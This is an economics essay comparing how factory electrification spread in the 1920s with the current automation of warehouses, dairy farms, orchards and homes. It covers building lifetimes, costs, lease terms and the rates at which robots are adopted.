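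Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became common only in the 1920s, though a few manufacturers had used it earlier. It let firms place machines in the order of the work. Without overhead shafts, firms could also install travelling cranes and skylights and build lighter roofs. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive made single-storey factories practical, with materials moving in a line from one end to the other.

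Electric motors benefited factories more by raising output than by saving energy. Group motors typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those manufacturers were probably the satisfied ones, so the average gain may have been smaller.

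Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how late the gains came. The last three columns are indexes, with 1899 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machines | Output per hour worked | Capital in use | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 186 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 317 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 341 | 107 |

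David and Wright find that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few inventions cannot explain it. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that growth-accounting studies, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's gain to electricity.

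### Why it took so long

David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old plants that were still worth running. This is an example of the scrapping rule, and there is some direct evidence for it. Damron collected state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 and found that cotton mills with steam engines switched to electricity sooner than mills with water wheels. A water wheel costs very little to run once installed, so its owner had less to gain from switching.

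Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909 manufacturers still generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity, and small firms often could not afford a power plant. By 1919 manufacturers bought the current for 57% of their motor capacity. David and Wright say factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

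Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue in *Powering Up Productivity* that the main barrier was a lack of cheap power, and that factories could reorganise quickly once they had it. They compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little, and checked whether the gap in labour productivity widened faster in counties within 70 km of a large hydroelectric plant, where power was cheap. It widened by about 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920. When they compared industries without the local comparison, the gains did not appear until 1930, which matches David's account.

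That is a serious challenge to David, but old buildings may still have mattered. The data are totals for each industry in each county, so fast gains near a dam could have come from firms that built new factories there. The map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, and some of the plants may not have been running in 1900, which makes the earliest gains harder to attribute to cheap power. Results based on a list of plants from 1900 were noisier, with gains by 1920.

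Britain's experience fits the price explanation fairly well. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its manufacturing was roughly as electrified as American manufacturing. David and Wright attribute this to the advantage of following a pioneer and copying a mature technology. Britain had industrialised first, so it presumably had many old mills, but they did not prevent a fast change.

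Even when power was cheap, engineers had to learn how to use it. In 1926 they were still arguing about whether to drive machines in groups or give each its own motor. Most machine tools of 1901 were not designed to take their own motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Some utilities offered expertise along with electricity. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free.

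Atkeson and Kehoe built a model around this kind of knowledge in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*. A plant's productivity depends on its design, which is fixed when the firm builds it, and on the know-how people gain from running it. A new plant has a better design, but its staff have to start learning again. Suppose an old mill's staff get 40% more out of it than a new team would, and a new design is 20% better. The new mill produces about 14% less than the old one at first. If its staff improve by 5% a year while the old mill's staff have nothing left to learn, the new mill pulls ahead after about three years. An owner who needs the income now may keep the old mill instead.

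The model produces slow adoption and a delay in productivity growth similar to the one in the data, but building lifetimes have almost nothing to do with either result. Owners are reluctant to switch because they would lose their expertise in the old technology, however durable the old building is. In a later version, published in 2007, Atkeson and Kehoe found that a transition is this slow only if firms know a lot about the old technology when it begins.

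Workers also needed new, fairly general skills. David and Wright think that electrified factories required people who could read, follow instructions and switch between routines, and that the spread of American high schools supplied them. They use this to help explain why the same technology raised productivity less in Britain, where provision for training was weaker. Their argument does less to explain why adoption was slow.

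### New plants, conversions and old shafts

Nobody collected national data on how power was distributed within factories, so the share of factories that changed through new construction is unknown. The 78% figure for 1929 includes motors that were still turning overhead shafts. A former employee of a Maine shoe factory told Devine that it kept its line shafts until 1962.

New plants electrified first. Devine writes that few manufacturers were willing to write off equipment early, whereas a firm building a new plant could design it around unit drive and purchased power. In North Carolina, new cotton mills overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and three of those had bought an existing factory. The state's industry was young and growing, which helped. By 1929 its cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity, compared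 with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

But many existing factories converted as well. Steam-powered mills were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered ones to have adopted electricity by the next state report, so at least 8% of them must have switched between reports. Even if the reports were two years apart, that is faster than buildings normally turn over. Damron also traced 1,140 plants in other industries from 1915 to 1920. The share with electricity rose from 24% to 36%, so about one in six of those without it adopted it within five years. Because these were the same plants throughout, new firms cannot account for any of the increase.

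The gain from converting a plant is less clear. Mills that adopted electricity raised output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than those with none, while mills that combined it with steam or water showed no clear advantage. Premise 1 would lead us to expect this if the mixed mills had kept their old shafts. However, the comparison is between different mills, and Damron could not observe how any of them arranged their machines.

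In the other industries, electric plants produced much more per worker than non-electric plants, but plants that switched to electricity closed less than half of the gap. Damron takes this as a sign that established factories could not reorganise fully without a substantial redesign or a new building. Part of the gap may exist because better-run firms adopted electricity first.

Some owners reorganised within their existing buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building after it took out the shafting. Much of what owners had to remove was equipment, such as the engine, shafts and belts, which they could take out without demolishing anything. But conversion could not turn a multi-storey mill into a single-storey one.

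The age of the capital stock is a further problem for David's explanation, because the survival of old plants cannot explain why new ones were not better. The amount of capital in manufacturing more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so even if all the 1899 capital had survived, it would have made up less than a third of the total by 1919. Most factory capital was therefore less than twenty years old when the productivity boom began, and firms had installed it when they could have chosen motors. Many chose steam, or group drive with its short shafts.

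The 1920s are sometimes cited as evidence that owners will replace plants quickly when it pays. David and Wright credit the decade's favourable investment climate with giving firms the chance to build fully electrified factories. Hourly wages in industry, adjusted for prices, were also 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before, partly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages should have made more old plants too expensive to keep running.

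Yet the capital stock grew by only 8% between 1919 and 1929, after growing by 71% in the previous decade. If capital lost 5% of its value a year in both periods, new investment was about 10% of the stock each year before 1919 and less than 6% after it. Turnover could have sped up in the 1920s only if firms scrapped old assets at a far higher rate. That is possible, since the figures combine buildings with machines and inventories and do not record what firms retired. But the simpler explanation is that firms built better plants and rearranged existing ones, without building unusually many new ones, so the boom is poor evidence against premise 3.

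### As a guide to robots

People who apply this history to robots usually draw on the part about layout. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* disputes the comparison of humanoid robots to the electric motor, noting that the first factories to replace steam engines with motors kept the same floor plan. On this view, a humanoid at an old workbench is like the motor in the Taftville basement, because it takes over a job without changing the arrangement that made the job necessary. The mixed mills in North Carolina are the best evidence for this view, and Amazon's expectation that a purpose-built warehouse will save more labour than an overhauled one also supports it.

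*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that new mills drove the earlier adoption of steam power, while few existing mills switched from water. But many of the smaller new mills opened with water power and then became locked in to it. New warehouses built without automation may become locked in the same way.

Rahul Garg of Siemens, which sells factory automation, argues the opposite, that a robot's human shape allows "a very easy drop-in" for existing labour. He has a product to promote, but the two technologies do differ in what they save. Putting a motor on the old shafts saved a fraction of an already tiny fuel bill and left the factory needing as many workers as before, whereas a robot that does a worker's job at the old bench saves a wage. In 1934 the economist Harry Jerome estimated that moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Electrified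 factories had to be rearranged to save that money, but a capable enough mobile robot could save much of it by doing the carrying. So the layout may matter less for robots than it did for motors, at least for the first large gains.

The lesson about know-how is harder to apply to automation. Atkeson and Kehoe expect a slow transition when firms have a great deal of experience with the old technology, as firms today have with sites run by people. But in their model each new plant has to learn for itself. If most of the skill in an automated site is in software, a firm can copy it to the next site on the day it opens, and the new plant does not start as far behind. Firms adopting electric motors could not copy a foreman's experience in this way.

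David and Wright were wary of prediction by analogy. They thought the electric case showed that it was too early, in 1999, to be disappointed with computers, but not how fast computers would spread from then on. The same caution seems right for robots. Electrification took forty years, but buildings account for only part of that time, since utilities were still stringing wires and toolmakers were still redesigning the lathe.

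## Converting existing buildings, and who pays when they are leased

Many American mills removed their overhead shafts but kept their buildings. Walmart is similarly refitting the 42 regional distribution centres that supply its US stores. Its programme is probably the best test so far of premise 4, that converting existing sites is slow or costly.

### What a conversion involves

A conversion starts with a survey. Engineers drill into the slab to measure its thickness, map how level the floor is, and check the columns, roof frame, power connection and sprinkler water supply. They also study the site's order records to work out how many lifts and robots the flow of goods requires. Contractors order transformers and switchgear early, since in recent years these have often taken a year or more to arrive.

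If the site has to keep running, the operator moves the goods from one zone to other aisles, parked trailers or another building. Contractors strip out the old racks, grind the floor, lay cables, bolt down the new structure and fit sprinklers inside it. During commissioning, engineers run test cases through the machines, then a small share of real orders, then more, until the customer accepts the system. The crew can then clear the next zone.

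| Feature | How an owner can change it | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Power | New transformer, switchgear and cables, if the utility has capacity | Short stoppage at the changeover |
| Racking | Unbolt and replace | Closes one zone at a time |
| Floor surface | Grind down high spots or add a thin topping | Closes one zone at a time |
| Sprinklers | New heads, pipes, pumps and tanks | Closes one zone at a time |
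| Slab thickness | Break out the concrete and pour it again | Usually empties the building |
| Roof height | Jack up the roof and lengthen the columns, or build a taller extension | Closes most of the building, or needs spare land |
| Column spacing | Replace the roof frame | Close to building a new warehouse |

Suppliers can sometimes design around building features that are hard to change. The system that Symbotic, a Massachusetts company, makes for Walmart relies less on height than a crane system does. According to Symbotic's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with US regulators in November 2025, its robots store cases without pallets or trays, as little as 10 millimetres apart, on many levels inside the building. The extra capacity comes mostly from removing empty space between goods. In 2025 Symbotic also announced a new storage structure that it says can shrink the footprint by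 up to 40%.

Symbotic tells investors that customers get the full benefit of its system in an existing warehouse, and that rival systems of similar scope typically need a new one. That is a sales claim, and better evidence is that Walmart tried the system and then bought it three more times. However, Walmart also owned about 13% of Symbotic in 2025, so it gains when its orders raise the share price.

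### Walmart's 42 distribution centres

According to Symbotic and Walmart's *Walmart Teams Up with Symbotic to Implement Industry-Leading Supply Chain Automation System*, the first system went into a regional distribution centre in Brooksville, Florida, in 2017. The companies spent four years improving it before Walmart ordered systems for 25 more centres in 2021. In May 2022 Walmart extended the deal to all 42. Symbotic must start work on the last system by the end of 2029.

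Symbotic's figures suggest that each system takes roughly two years from signed order to customer acceptance. In the year to September 2025, the number of accepted systems rose by 23, from 25 to 48. An average of about 47 were in deployment that year, meaning ordered but not yet accepted. Dividing 47 by 23 a year gives the estimate.

If the last systems also take two years, Walmart will finish converting its 42 centres around the end of 2031, after about ten and a half years. That is four centres a year, or 9.5% of the network. At the 1.2% yearly retirement rate that fits the Energy Department's median warehouse lifetime, Walmart would replace one centre every two years, so its conversions are about eight times as fast as ordinary replacement. They are also a little faster than the 15-year cycle on which firms might replace handling equipment anyway.

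Installation is also getting quicker. In the quarter to September 2025, the time from the start of installation to acceptance by Symbotic's largest customer was nearly three months shorter than the past average, according to a transcript of *SYM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Symbotic's managers also say that the new storage structure can be installed in a single phase (MarketBeat, *Symbotic Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). That would remove much of the waiting between zones, but an operator would have to store more of its goods elsewhere.

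It is harder to tell how much Walmart had finished by late 2026, because Symbotic counts systems rather than buildings, and one building can hold several. Its count of 48 accepted systems in September 2025 also covered all its customers. If Symbotic kept finishing systems at the same pace, it had about 75 by November 2026. Symbotic (2026) reported 77 systems in deployment at the end of June 2026, up from 50 nine months earlier.

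Walmart measures progress by the share of its stores that automated centres supply. In 2023 it told investors that such centres would serve about 65% of its stores by early 2026, and that its average cost per unit could fall by about 20%. By late 2025 about 60% of stores were receiving some freight from them, so the programme was close to schedule on that measure. However, the measure includes stores that still get most of their goods from manual sites. The companies have published much less about how many workers a converted centre needs, which is the figure that matters most for automation.

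The 2022 extension added about $6.1 billion to Symbotic's order book, partly for the 17 centres new to the deal and partly for extra systems in the other 25. That averages $145 million a centre if Walmart spread the money over all 42, or $360 million if it all went to the 17. At a 10% annual charge, $250 million, about the middle of that range, costs as much each year as 500 workers at $50,000 each. A new site costs more. Walmart's planned centre in Georgia is priced at $1.3 billion, though it will pack online orders instead of supplying stores.

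Because conversion costs are hard to predict, Walmart's contract with Symbotic has it pay for labour and materials plus a set profit. The cost is capped only in certain cases, so Walmart bears most of the risk of overruns. Symbotic seems to be getting its costs under control. Its gross margin on systems rose from 14% in fiscal 2024 to 19% in fiscal 2025 and 21% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, though some of that rise may come from higher prices.

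On 29 October 2026 Walmart committed about another $6 billion over several years, mainly for added automation at 25 of the regional centres, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement* (2026). The sum includes $125 million to develop new racking and other technology. An owner may therefore keep adding machines to a converted building as the technology improves. Ehsan (2026), in *Walmart's Robot Warehouse Partner Symbotic Just Had Its First Profitable Year*, reported that Symbotic expects this work to bring in revenue for more than a decade.

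The supplier's capacity is now at least as tight a limit as the buildings. In November 2026 Symbotic had $22.3 billion of orders, about eight years of work at its latest annual sales of $2.8 billion. Sales grew by 25% that year, and if that growth continued, Symbotic could clear the orders in a little over four years.

Few other owners are converting buildings nearly as fast. By Prologis' and L.E.K.'s figures, firms add automated storage to only about 0.05% of US warehouse space a year. Walmart has large, busy centres of a similar kind and can afford to wait years to recover its investment. Its programme shows that premise 4 can fail for such an owner, but not whether the premise holds for smaller sites.

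### A grocery warehouse and three car plants

Some conversions now involve smaller sites. In March 2026 Symbotic and Associated Wholesale Grocers, a cooperative that supplies independent supermarkets, agreed to automate a warehouse in Pearl River, Louisiana (Symbotic 2026). Workers there handle more than 22 million cases of dry groceries a year by hand, or about 60,000 a day. That is about a third of the average for Symbotic's 48 systems, which together shipped more than eight million cases a day in late 2025, or about 170,000 each. If the project is profitable, many more warehouses would be worth converting.

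Car makers have converted whole factories in two to three years. Starting in 2018, Volkswagen spent about €1.2 billion converting its plant in Zwickau, Germany, from petrol to electric cars. It converted one assembly line while the other kept working. The first electric cars came off the line in November 2019 and the last petrol car in June 2020. General Motors instead shut its Detroit-Hamtramck plant in early 2020, spent $2.2 billion converting it, and began building electric trucks there in late 2021.

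Both projects changed what the factory makes, and automation was part of that change. Ford's plan for its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which opened in 1955, is a better example of a change in layout. In August 2025 Ford announced that it would spend nearly $2 billion there and replace the single long assembly line with three shorter ones that build the front, the rear and the battery section separately, then join them. It expected 40% fewer workstations, 15% faster assembly and about 2,200 hourly workers, about 600 fewer than before. Production should start in 2027.

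The electrified mills in North Carolina seemed to need new buildings to get the full gain from a new layout. Ford expects to get a large part of the gain in a seventy-year-old building, because a wide single-storey plant has few obstacles to a new layout. But Ford's figures are forecasts, and much of the saving comes from a simpler vehicle with fewer parts.

Car plants also have a regular opportunity to convert, because they already shut down or slow down every several years to prepare for a new model. A warehouse that ships food every day has no such pause, so phased installation is far more important there.

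### The tenant's problem

Walmart owns most of its US distribution centres, so it can plan decades ahead, but many warehouse operators are tenants. Perhaps half to two-thirds of US warehouse space is rented, with a higher share among the large modern buildings that property funds like to own. Estimates vary because some leave out warehouses that firms own and use themselves.

US warehouse leases commonly run five to seven years, although a tenant taking a very large building may sign for ten or more. Fixed automation lasts much longer. Walmart, for example, has committed by contract to at least 15 years of software support for each system.

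Suppose a system costs $20 million, has no resale value, and costs $2 million to remove. The table spreads these costs over the years that the tenant can use the system, with 8% interest.

| Years of use | Yearly cost | Jobs at $50,000 a year it must replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.4 million | 107 |
| 10 | $3.1 million | 62 |
| 15 | $2.4 million | 48 |

To recover the same investment, a tenant who might have to leave after five years needs to save more than twice as much labour each year as an owner who can stay for fifteen. Lease length matters much less for cheap and quick projects, because the two-year payback common in L.E.K.'s survey is shorter than almost any lease.

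The $2 million removal cost comes from the restoration clause in many leases, which requires the tenant to return the building as it was. The tenant must take out the racks, cut off the floor bolts, fill the holes and often remove the cables, even if the next tenant wants to keep them. In English law, the Landlord and Tenant Act 1927 reduces this burden by limiting a landlord's claim for disrepair to the resulting loss in the property's value, and by barring the claim if the building is about to be demolished.

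Staying when the lease ends is also risky, because a tenant with $20 million of machines bolted to the floor cannot credibly threaten to leave, so the landlord can ask for a higher rent. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An option to renew protects the tenant only if the lease also fixes the rent or a way of setting it. Many options set it at the market rent at the time, which gives some protection because it depends on what other tenants would pay for the building.

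The landlord has different reasons to hesitate. Savings on wages go to the tenant, while the landlord mainly wants a building that the next tenant will also like. A tall rack system that suits one grocer may put off other tenants. This split incentive also arises in rented homes, where the landlord would pay for insulation and the tenant would get the lower energy bills.

The cost of some improvements is easier to share because they stay useful. A larger power supply also helps a tenant who wants to charge electric lorries, so a landlord may pay for it and recover the money through the rent. A $3 million upgrade to a 500,000-square-foot warehouse, recovered at 8%, adds about 90 cents per square foot to the yearly rent over ten years, or $1.50 over five. A landlord could recover the cost of a better floor in the same way, but the natural time to replace a slab is between tenants. The tenant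 normally pays for racks, machines and the sprinklers inside them.

### Ways round the lease

The simplest remedy is a longer lease. A tenant planning heavy automation may sign for 15 or 20 years, often for a building that the developer designs around the system. An owner-occupier who wants cash to buy the machines can sell the building to an investor and rent it back on similar terms. But a long lease shifts the risk to the tenant, who has to pay the rent even if sales fall or the machines go out of date.

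A lease can also specify who owns each part of the automation, which changes the landlord accepts, what the tenant may leave behind, and whether a lender can enter the building to recover machines if the tenant stops paying. Lender access matters because a bank will lend little against a machine it may not be able to reach. Such clauses cost little beyond legal fees, so they could spread quickly if demand for automation rose.

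Subscriptions move the risk to the robot maker, which can send the machines to another customer if a tenant leaves. This works well for mobile robots but badly for fixed storage, where much of the cost is design, installation and steel cut to fit one building.

One company can also own the machines and sell the warehouse's services, so that customers don't have to buy automation. Symbotic and the investor SoftBank set up a joint venture to do this in 2023, called GreenBox and now trading as Exol. The venture committed to buying at least $7.5 billion of Symbotic's systems over six years. Several customers can share one site, which spreads the cost and makes losing any one of them less serious. The model is still financially unproven. Symbotic, which owns 35% of the venture, recorded a $22 million loss on investments of this type in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from $8 million a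 year earlier.

There is little direct evidence on whether tenants automate less than owners. Amazon rents most of its floor space and still runs more than a million robots, though it is so large that landlords will build what it asks for and sign long leases. Fixed automation is also unusually common in Prologis' Dutch warehouses, which are let to tenants. So leasing does not rule out even the most demanding systems.

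Leasing may help some firms automate sooner. A tenant whose lease ends can move to a better building without having to sell or demolish the old one, whereas an owner may stay because the old site is already paid for. The old building then goes to a firm with less need for automation, so the move does little to speed up the conversion of the building stock.

The best comparisons of tenants and owners come from other kinds of investment. In a 2012 study of US homes, the economist Lucas Davis found that renters were less likely than owners to have energy-efficient fridges, dishwashers and washing machines, after allowing for income. In a 2000 study of US corn growers, Meredith Soule, Abebayehu Tegene and Keith Wiebe found that farmers who paid rent as a share of the crop were about as likely as owners to use conservation tillage, which can pay off within a season or so. Both these farmers and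 those who paid cash rent were less likely than owners to adopt measures that take many years to pay off.

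## Farms and homes

A large company can compare the cost of a new or converted site with the wages it would save. Farmers and householders own far more sites, most of them small, and they often care as much about free time or privacy as about money. A farmer with no successor may refuse any investment that takes ten years to pay off, however good the return.

### Milking robots and their barns

A milking robot is a stall with a mechanical arm. A cow walks in when she likes, usually for the feed, and her collar identifies her. If she is due for milking, the arm cleans her teats, finds them with cameras and lasers, and attaches the cups. *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming* (Peña-Lévano, Burney and colleagues, 2025) reports that one robot costs about $250,000 and milks 60 to 70 cows a day.

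Cows have to be able to walk to a milking robot. Many old barns are tie-stall barns, where each cow is tethered and a worker brings the milking machine to her. A robot won't work there until the farmer switches to loose housing, where cows move freely.

Where cows already move freely in the barn, a milking robot mostly needs floor space. Advisers in *Puzzelen met melkrobots in bestaande stallen* (2025), an article in the Dutch dairy magazine *Veeteelt*, recommend at least four metres of open floor in front of the robot, alleys three to four and a half metres wide, and a separate pen for 7% to 12% of the herd. Old barns are often too cramped for this, so farmers put two robots side by side or give up part of the feed passage. A Flemish family with 280 cows in two linked barns replaced their milking parlour with four robots, which ended three four-hour milkings a day. Adding a new wing would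 have been harder, because Flanders has a freeze on permits.

Dairy barns retrofitted for milking robots seem to produce as much milk as new ones. In *Factors associated with productivity on automatic milking system dairy farms*, Siewert, Salfer and Endres (2018) compared 33 farms in Minnesota and Wisconsin and found no link between whether a barn was new or retrofitted and its milk per robot or per cow. *Forecasting Milking Efficiency of Dairy Cows Milked in an Automatic Milking System* found no such link either. A sample of 33 farms could miss a modest difference, but would probably have shown a large one.

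Utah State University Extension's *A Financial Analysis of Alternative Levels of Facility Investment* modelled a hypothetical farm that milks 120 cows and buys two robots.

| Option | Building cost | Milking labour per day | Assumed rise in milk | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old milking system | none | 9 hours | none | none |
| Robots in the existing barn | $70,000 | 3 hours | 6% | $6,659 |
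| Robots in a new open-sided barn | $470,000 | 2 hours | 10.5% | $9,145 |
| Robots in a new enclosed barn | $920,000 | 2 hours | 16% | $10,485 |

The cheap conversion saves six of the seven hours that a new barn would save. The new barns have higher net returns only because the model assumes they produce more milk. At the model's prices, the enclosed barn's extra milk is worth about $50,000 a year after feed costs. Without that milk, the enclosed barn would net over $40,000 a year less than the conversion. The farms that Siewert and colleagues studied give little reason to expect that much extra milk.

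Still, many farmers who buy milking robots also build new barns. For *Farmers' Perceptions on Implementing Automatic Milking Systems in Large USA Dairies* (2024), Lage, Marques and colleagues surveyed 27 farms with at least seven robots each. Of these, 70% had built new barns, 19% had converted old ones and the rest had done both. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026), a US Department of Agriculture report, found that the newest barn on farms with robots was 9.4 years old on average, compared with 17 years on other farms. Growing farms need new barns anyway, so these figures don't prove that the robots required them.

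Installing robots in a barn without redesigning it can waste the investment, because farmers end up spending the saved hours fetching cows, according to the barn consultants in Ag Proud's *Four factors we see with successful robot retrofits*. Even among the farms Lage and colleagues studied, where most barns were new, nearly half reported that employees spent two to five hours a day on fetching.

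Measured labor savings are smaller than the model's but still large. On farms with 50 to 149 cows, McFadden and Raff found that operators with robots worked 0.19 hours per hundred pounds of milk, compared with 0.35 for those without. Canadian farmers reported spending 62% less time on milking, according to IAFBC's *Dairy Farmers Find Multiple Benefits with Robotic Milking*.

### Why adoption differs so much by country

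The next table shows how far milking robots have spread. The figures for Norway come from Mikalsen, Smistad and Roalkvam, in *Statistikksamling fra Ku- og Geitekontrollen 2025*; for Denmark, from the farm research organisation SEGES (2026); for the Netherlands, from Melkvee's *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie* (2024); for the US, from McFadden and Raff; and for South Korea, from *Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System*.

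| Country | Year | Share of dairy farms | Share of cows or milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2025 | no figure | 68% of cows |
| Denmark | 2026 | 40% of recorded herds | 34% of cows |
| Netherlands | 2023 | about 33% | no figure |
| United States | 2021 | 4% | 6% of milk |
| South Korea | 2024 | 3.3% | no figure |

Barns do limit the use of milking robots in Norway. About 76% of the country's cows lived in loose housing in 2025, where they can walk to a robot, and robots were already milking roughly nine in ten of those cows. Cows not in loose housing are kept in tie-stalls, which 44% of herds still use. Norwegian law will require loose housing from 2034, so farmers with tie-stalls must rebuild or quit by then.

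Existing barns explain much less of the low adoption of milking robots in the United States. About 80% of the farmers in Peña-Lévano and colleagues' survey of California and Wisconsin said they would not adopt robots, mainly because of the upfront cost. Some also had no successor or thought their current system worked well. Very large farms can milk cows quickly in a rotary parlour, a turning platform run by hired workers. Only 3% of US farms with 500 or more cows had robots in 2021, compared with 13% of those with 150 to 499.

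Milking was automated once before. Americans milked about 90% of their cows by hand in the early 1940s but only about half by 1950, according to McFadden and Raff. Farmers could use milking machines in their existing barns. The milking parlour, a separate room to which the cows walk, saved more labour but needed construction. Parlours were in 17% of milking facilities in 1971, 38% of farms in 2000 and 57% in 2021. Because they suit large herds, their share of milk output grew faster, and 88% of US milk now comes from them. Even so, the contrast between ten years for the machines and half a century for parlours fits premise 1 well.

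Farms also close much faster than barns fall down. Wisconsin had 11,542 dairy herds in 2012 and 5,321 in 2025. That is a loss of about 6% a year, five times the removal rate that fits the Energy Department's figures for warehouses. The state's milk output rose by 18% over the same period. The cows move to bigger farms, and the old barns stand empty or hold hay.

Farm closures also raise the share of herds with robots, even when no farmer buys one. SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2024) counted robots in 34% of recorded Danish herds in April 2024, six points below the July 2026 share. Between those dates, the number of herds with robots rose only from 651 to 707, while the number without them fell from 1,265 to 1,055. The fall in the total number of herds accounts for about half the rise in the share.

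For farms that stay in business, the best time to switch to milking robots is when the old milking equipment wears out. Melkvee's *Melkrobot op plaats één van meest voorkomende melksystemen* reports that robots made up 79% of newly delivered and renovated Dutch milking systems. The robots need replacing after about 15 years, according to Melkvee's *Vervanging oude melkrobots komt op stoom* (2019), so a barn with a 38-year service life will house two or three generations of them.

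### Orchards grown for robots

In an orchard, growers have to redesign the trees. A traditional apple tree is a round bush several metres across, and its leaves and branches hide much of the fruit from a camera and block a mechanical arm. Growers can instead plant dwarf trees close together and tie them to wires to form a flat "fruiting wall" with most of the apples in plain view.

Robots pick reasonably well from such walls, but slowly. Abhisesh Silwal and colleagues at Washington State University reported in 2017 that their robot picked 127 of the 150 apples it attempted on flat trees, taking six seconds for each. A good human picker takes perhaps one or two seconds. The clearest comparison of layouts is a 2020 study of greenhouse peppers by Boaz Arad and colleagues, whose robot harvested 61% of the fruit in growing conditions chosen to suit it and 18% in the conditions growers normally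 use. Premise 1 looks stronger here than in the dairy barn, since a robot that misses four peppers in five saves hardly any labour.

Orchard trees are replaced sooner than buildings, though. A modern orchard stays in the ground for about 20 years, so if growers replant evenly, half the land is replanted in ten. Growers have good reasons to replant even without robots, since fruiting walls yield more per acre, give better-coloured fruit and let people pick without ladders. New varieties also replace old ones in the shops.

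It is uncertain how much orchard land has already been replanted densely, but figures from Michigan allow a rough estimate. The state's apple growers' organisation counts about 15 million trees on some 34,500 acres, or more than 400 an acre. If old orchards have 200 trees an acre and new ones 1,000, new ones cover a little under 30% of the land. The share ready for robots may be lower, because densely planted trees aren't always flat.

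An orchard can even be ready before the machine. T&G, a New Zealand fruit company, spent several years planting and pruning trees to suit a picking robot made by Abundant Robotics, and began harvesting commercially with it in 2019. Abundant closed in 2021, but T&G's orchards were still productive and people could pick them.

### Field crops

Satellite guidance can steer a tractor along straight rows in a wheat field with almost no changes to the field. In a 2023 report, economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that farmers used automatic steering on more than half of the acreage of the main US field crops by the late 2010s. Hardly any farmers had it in 2001.

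Automatic steering still leaves a driver in the cab, but in 2022 John Deere showed a tractor that ploughs with nobody on board. In January 2025 it showed a newer version of the system, which uses 16 cameras and can be added to some existing tractors. The farmer still has to bring the machine to the field, and somebody has to refill the seed and clear blockages. But where a kit fits, farmers don't have to wait even the nine years that BEA assumes a tractor lasts. Premises 1 and 4 both fail for this kind of work, and the remaining question is how much of the job the machine can do.

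### What makes homes hard

Homes are difficult for the opposite reason, because the building can't change much and every one is different. A warehouse can put all its goods in identical bins, but a household robot has to cope with stairs, narrow rooms, pets, toys newly left on the floor, and cupboards that each household arranges differently. It also serves only one household, so it does far less paid work in a day than a warehouse robot.

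Research on disabled residents gives an idea of how well homes suit wheeled machines. A study for the US housing department, using 2011 data, found that about a third of homes had the basic structure needed to adapt them for someone with a mobility disability, but fewer than 1% would have let a wheelchair user live there independently. A robot faces somewhat fewer obstacles, since it rarely has to cross the front step or use the shower, and a household could keep a cheap one on each floor, as some already do with robot vacuums.

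Small, cheap changes to existing houses can help their occupants a good deal. In a Baltimore trial published in 2019, Sarah Szanton and colleagues gave low-income older people visits from a nurse and an occupational therapist, plus about $1,300 of repairs and equipment. Their difficulty with daily activities fell by 30% relative to a control group. A New Zealand trial found that handrails, grab bars and similar alterations cut injuries from falls at home by 26%. Neither trial involved robots, but the changes resemble those a robot might need, such as clear floors and handles that are easy to grip.

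### What household robots can do

The main household robot people buy is the vacuum cleaner. It can clean one floor by itself once someone has picked up any cables. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a model with a small arm that can lift objects of up to 300 grams, such as a sock, and several makers have since shown prototypes that climb stairs.

General-purpose machines are much less independent. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries due to start in 2026. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one before the launch, and a remote operator controlled it for every task she saw. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. 1X planned to have operators do the chores that the robot could not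 yet do, at times the owner agreed to. It also planned to use the recordings for training.

Research systems can do more without help, though not reliably. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting dishes in the sink and tidying bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training. In a 2025 competition on 50 simulated household chores, the winning entry scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished work.

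Remote operation moves the worker out of the house but saves little labour unless one operator can look after many robots. If a robot needs help a tenth of the time, one person could in principle handle close to ten. Some users want to control the robot themselves. In 2023 researchers left a slim wheeled robot with one arm for a week in the home of Henry Evans, who is almost completely paralysed. He operated it through a computer and could do small things for himself that he normally has to ask others to do.

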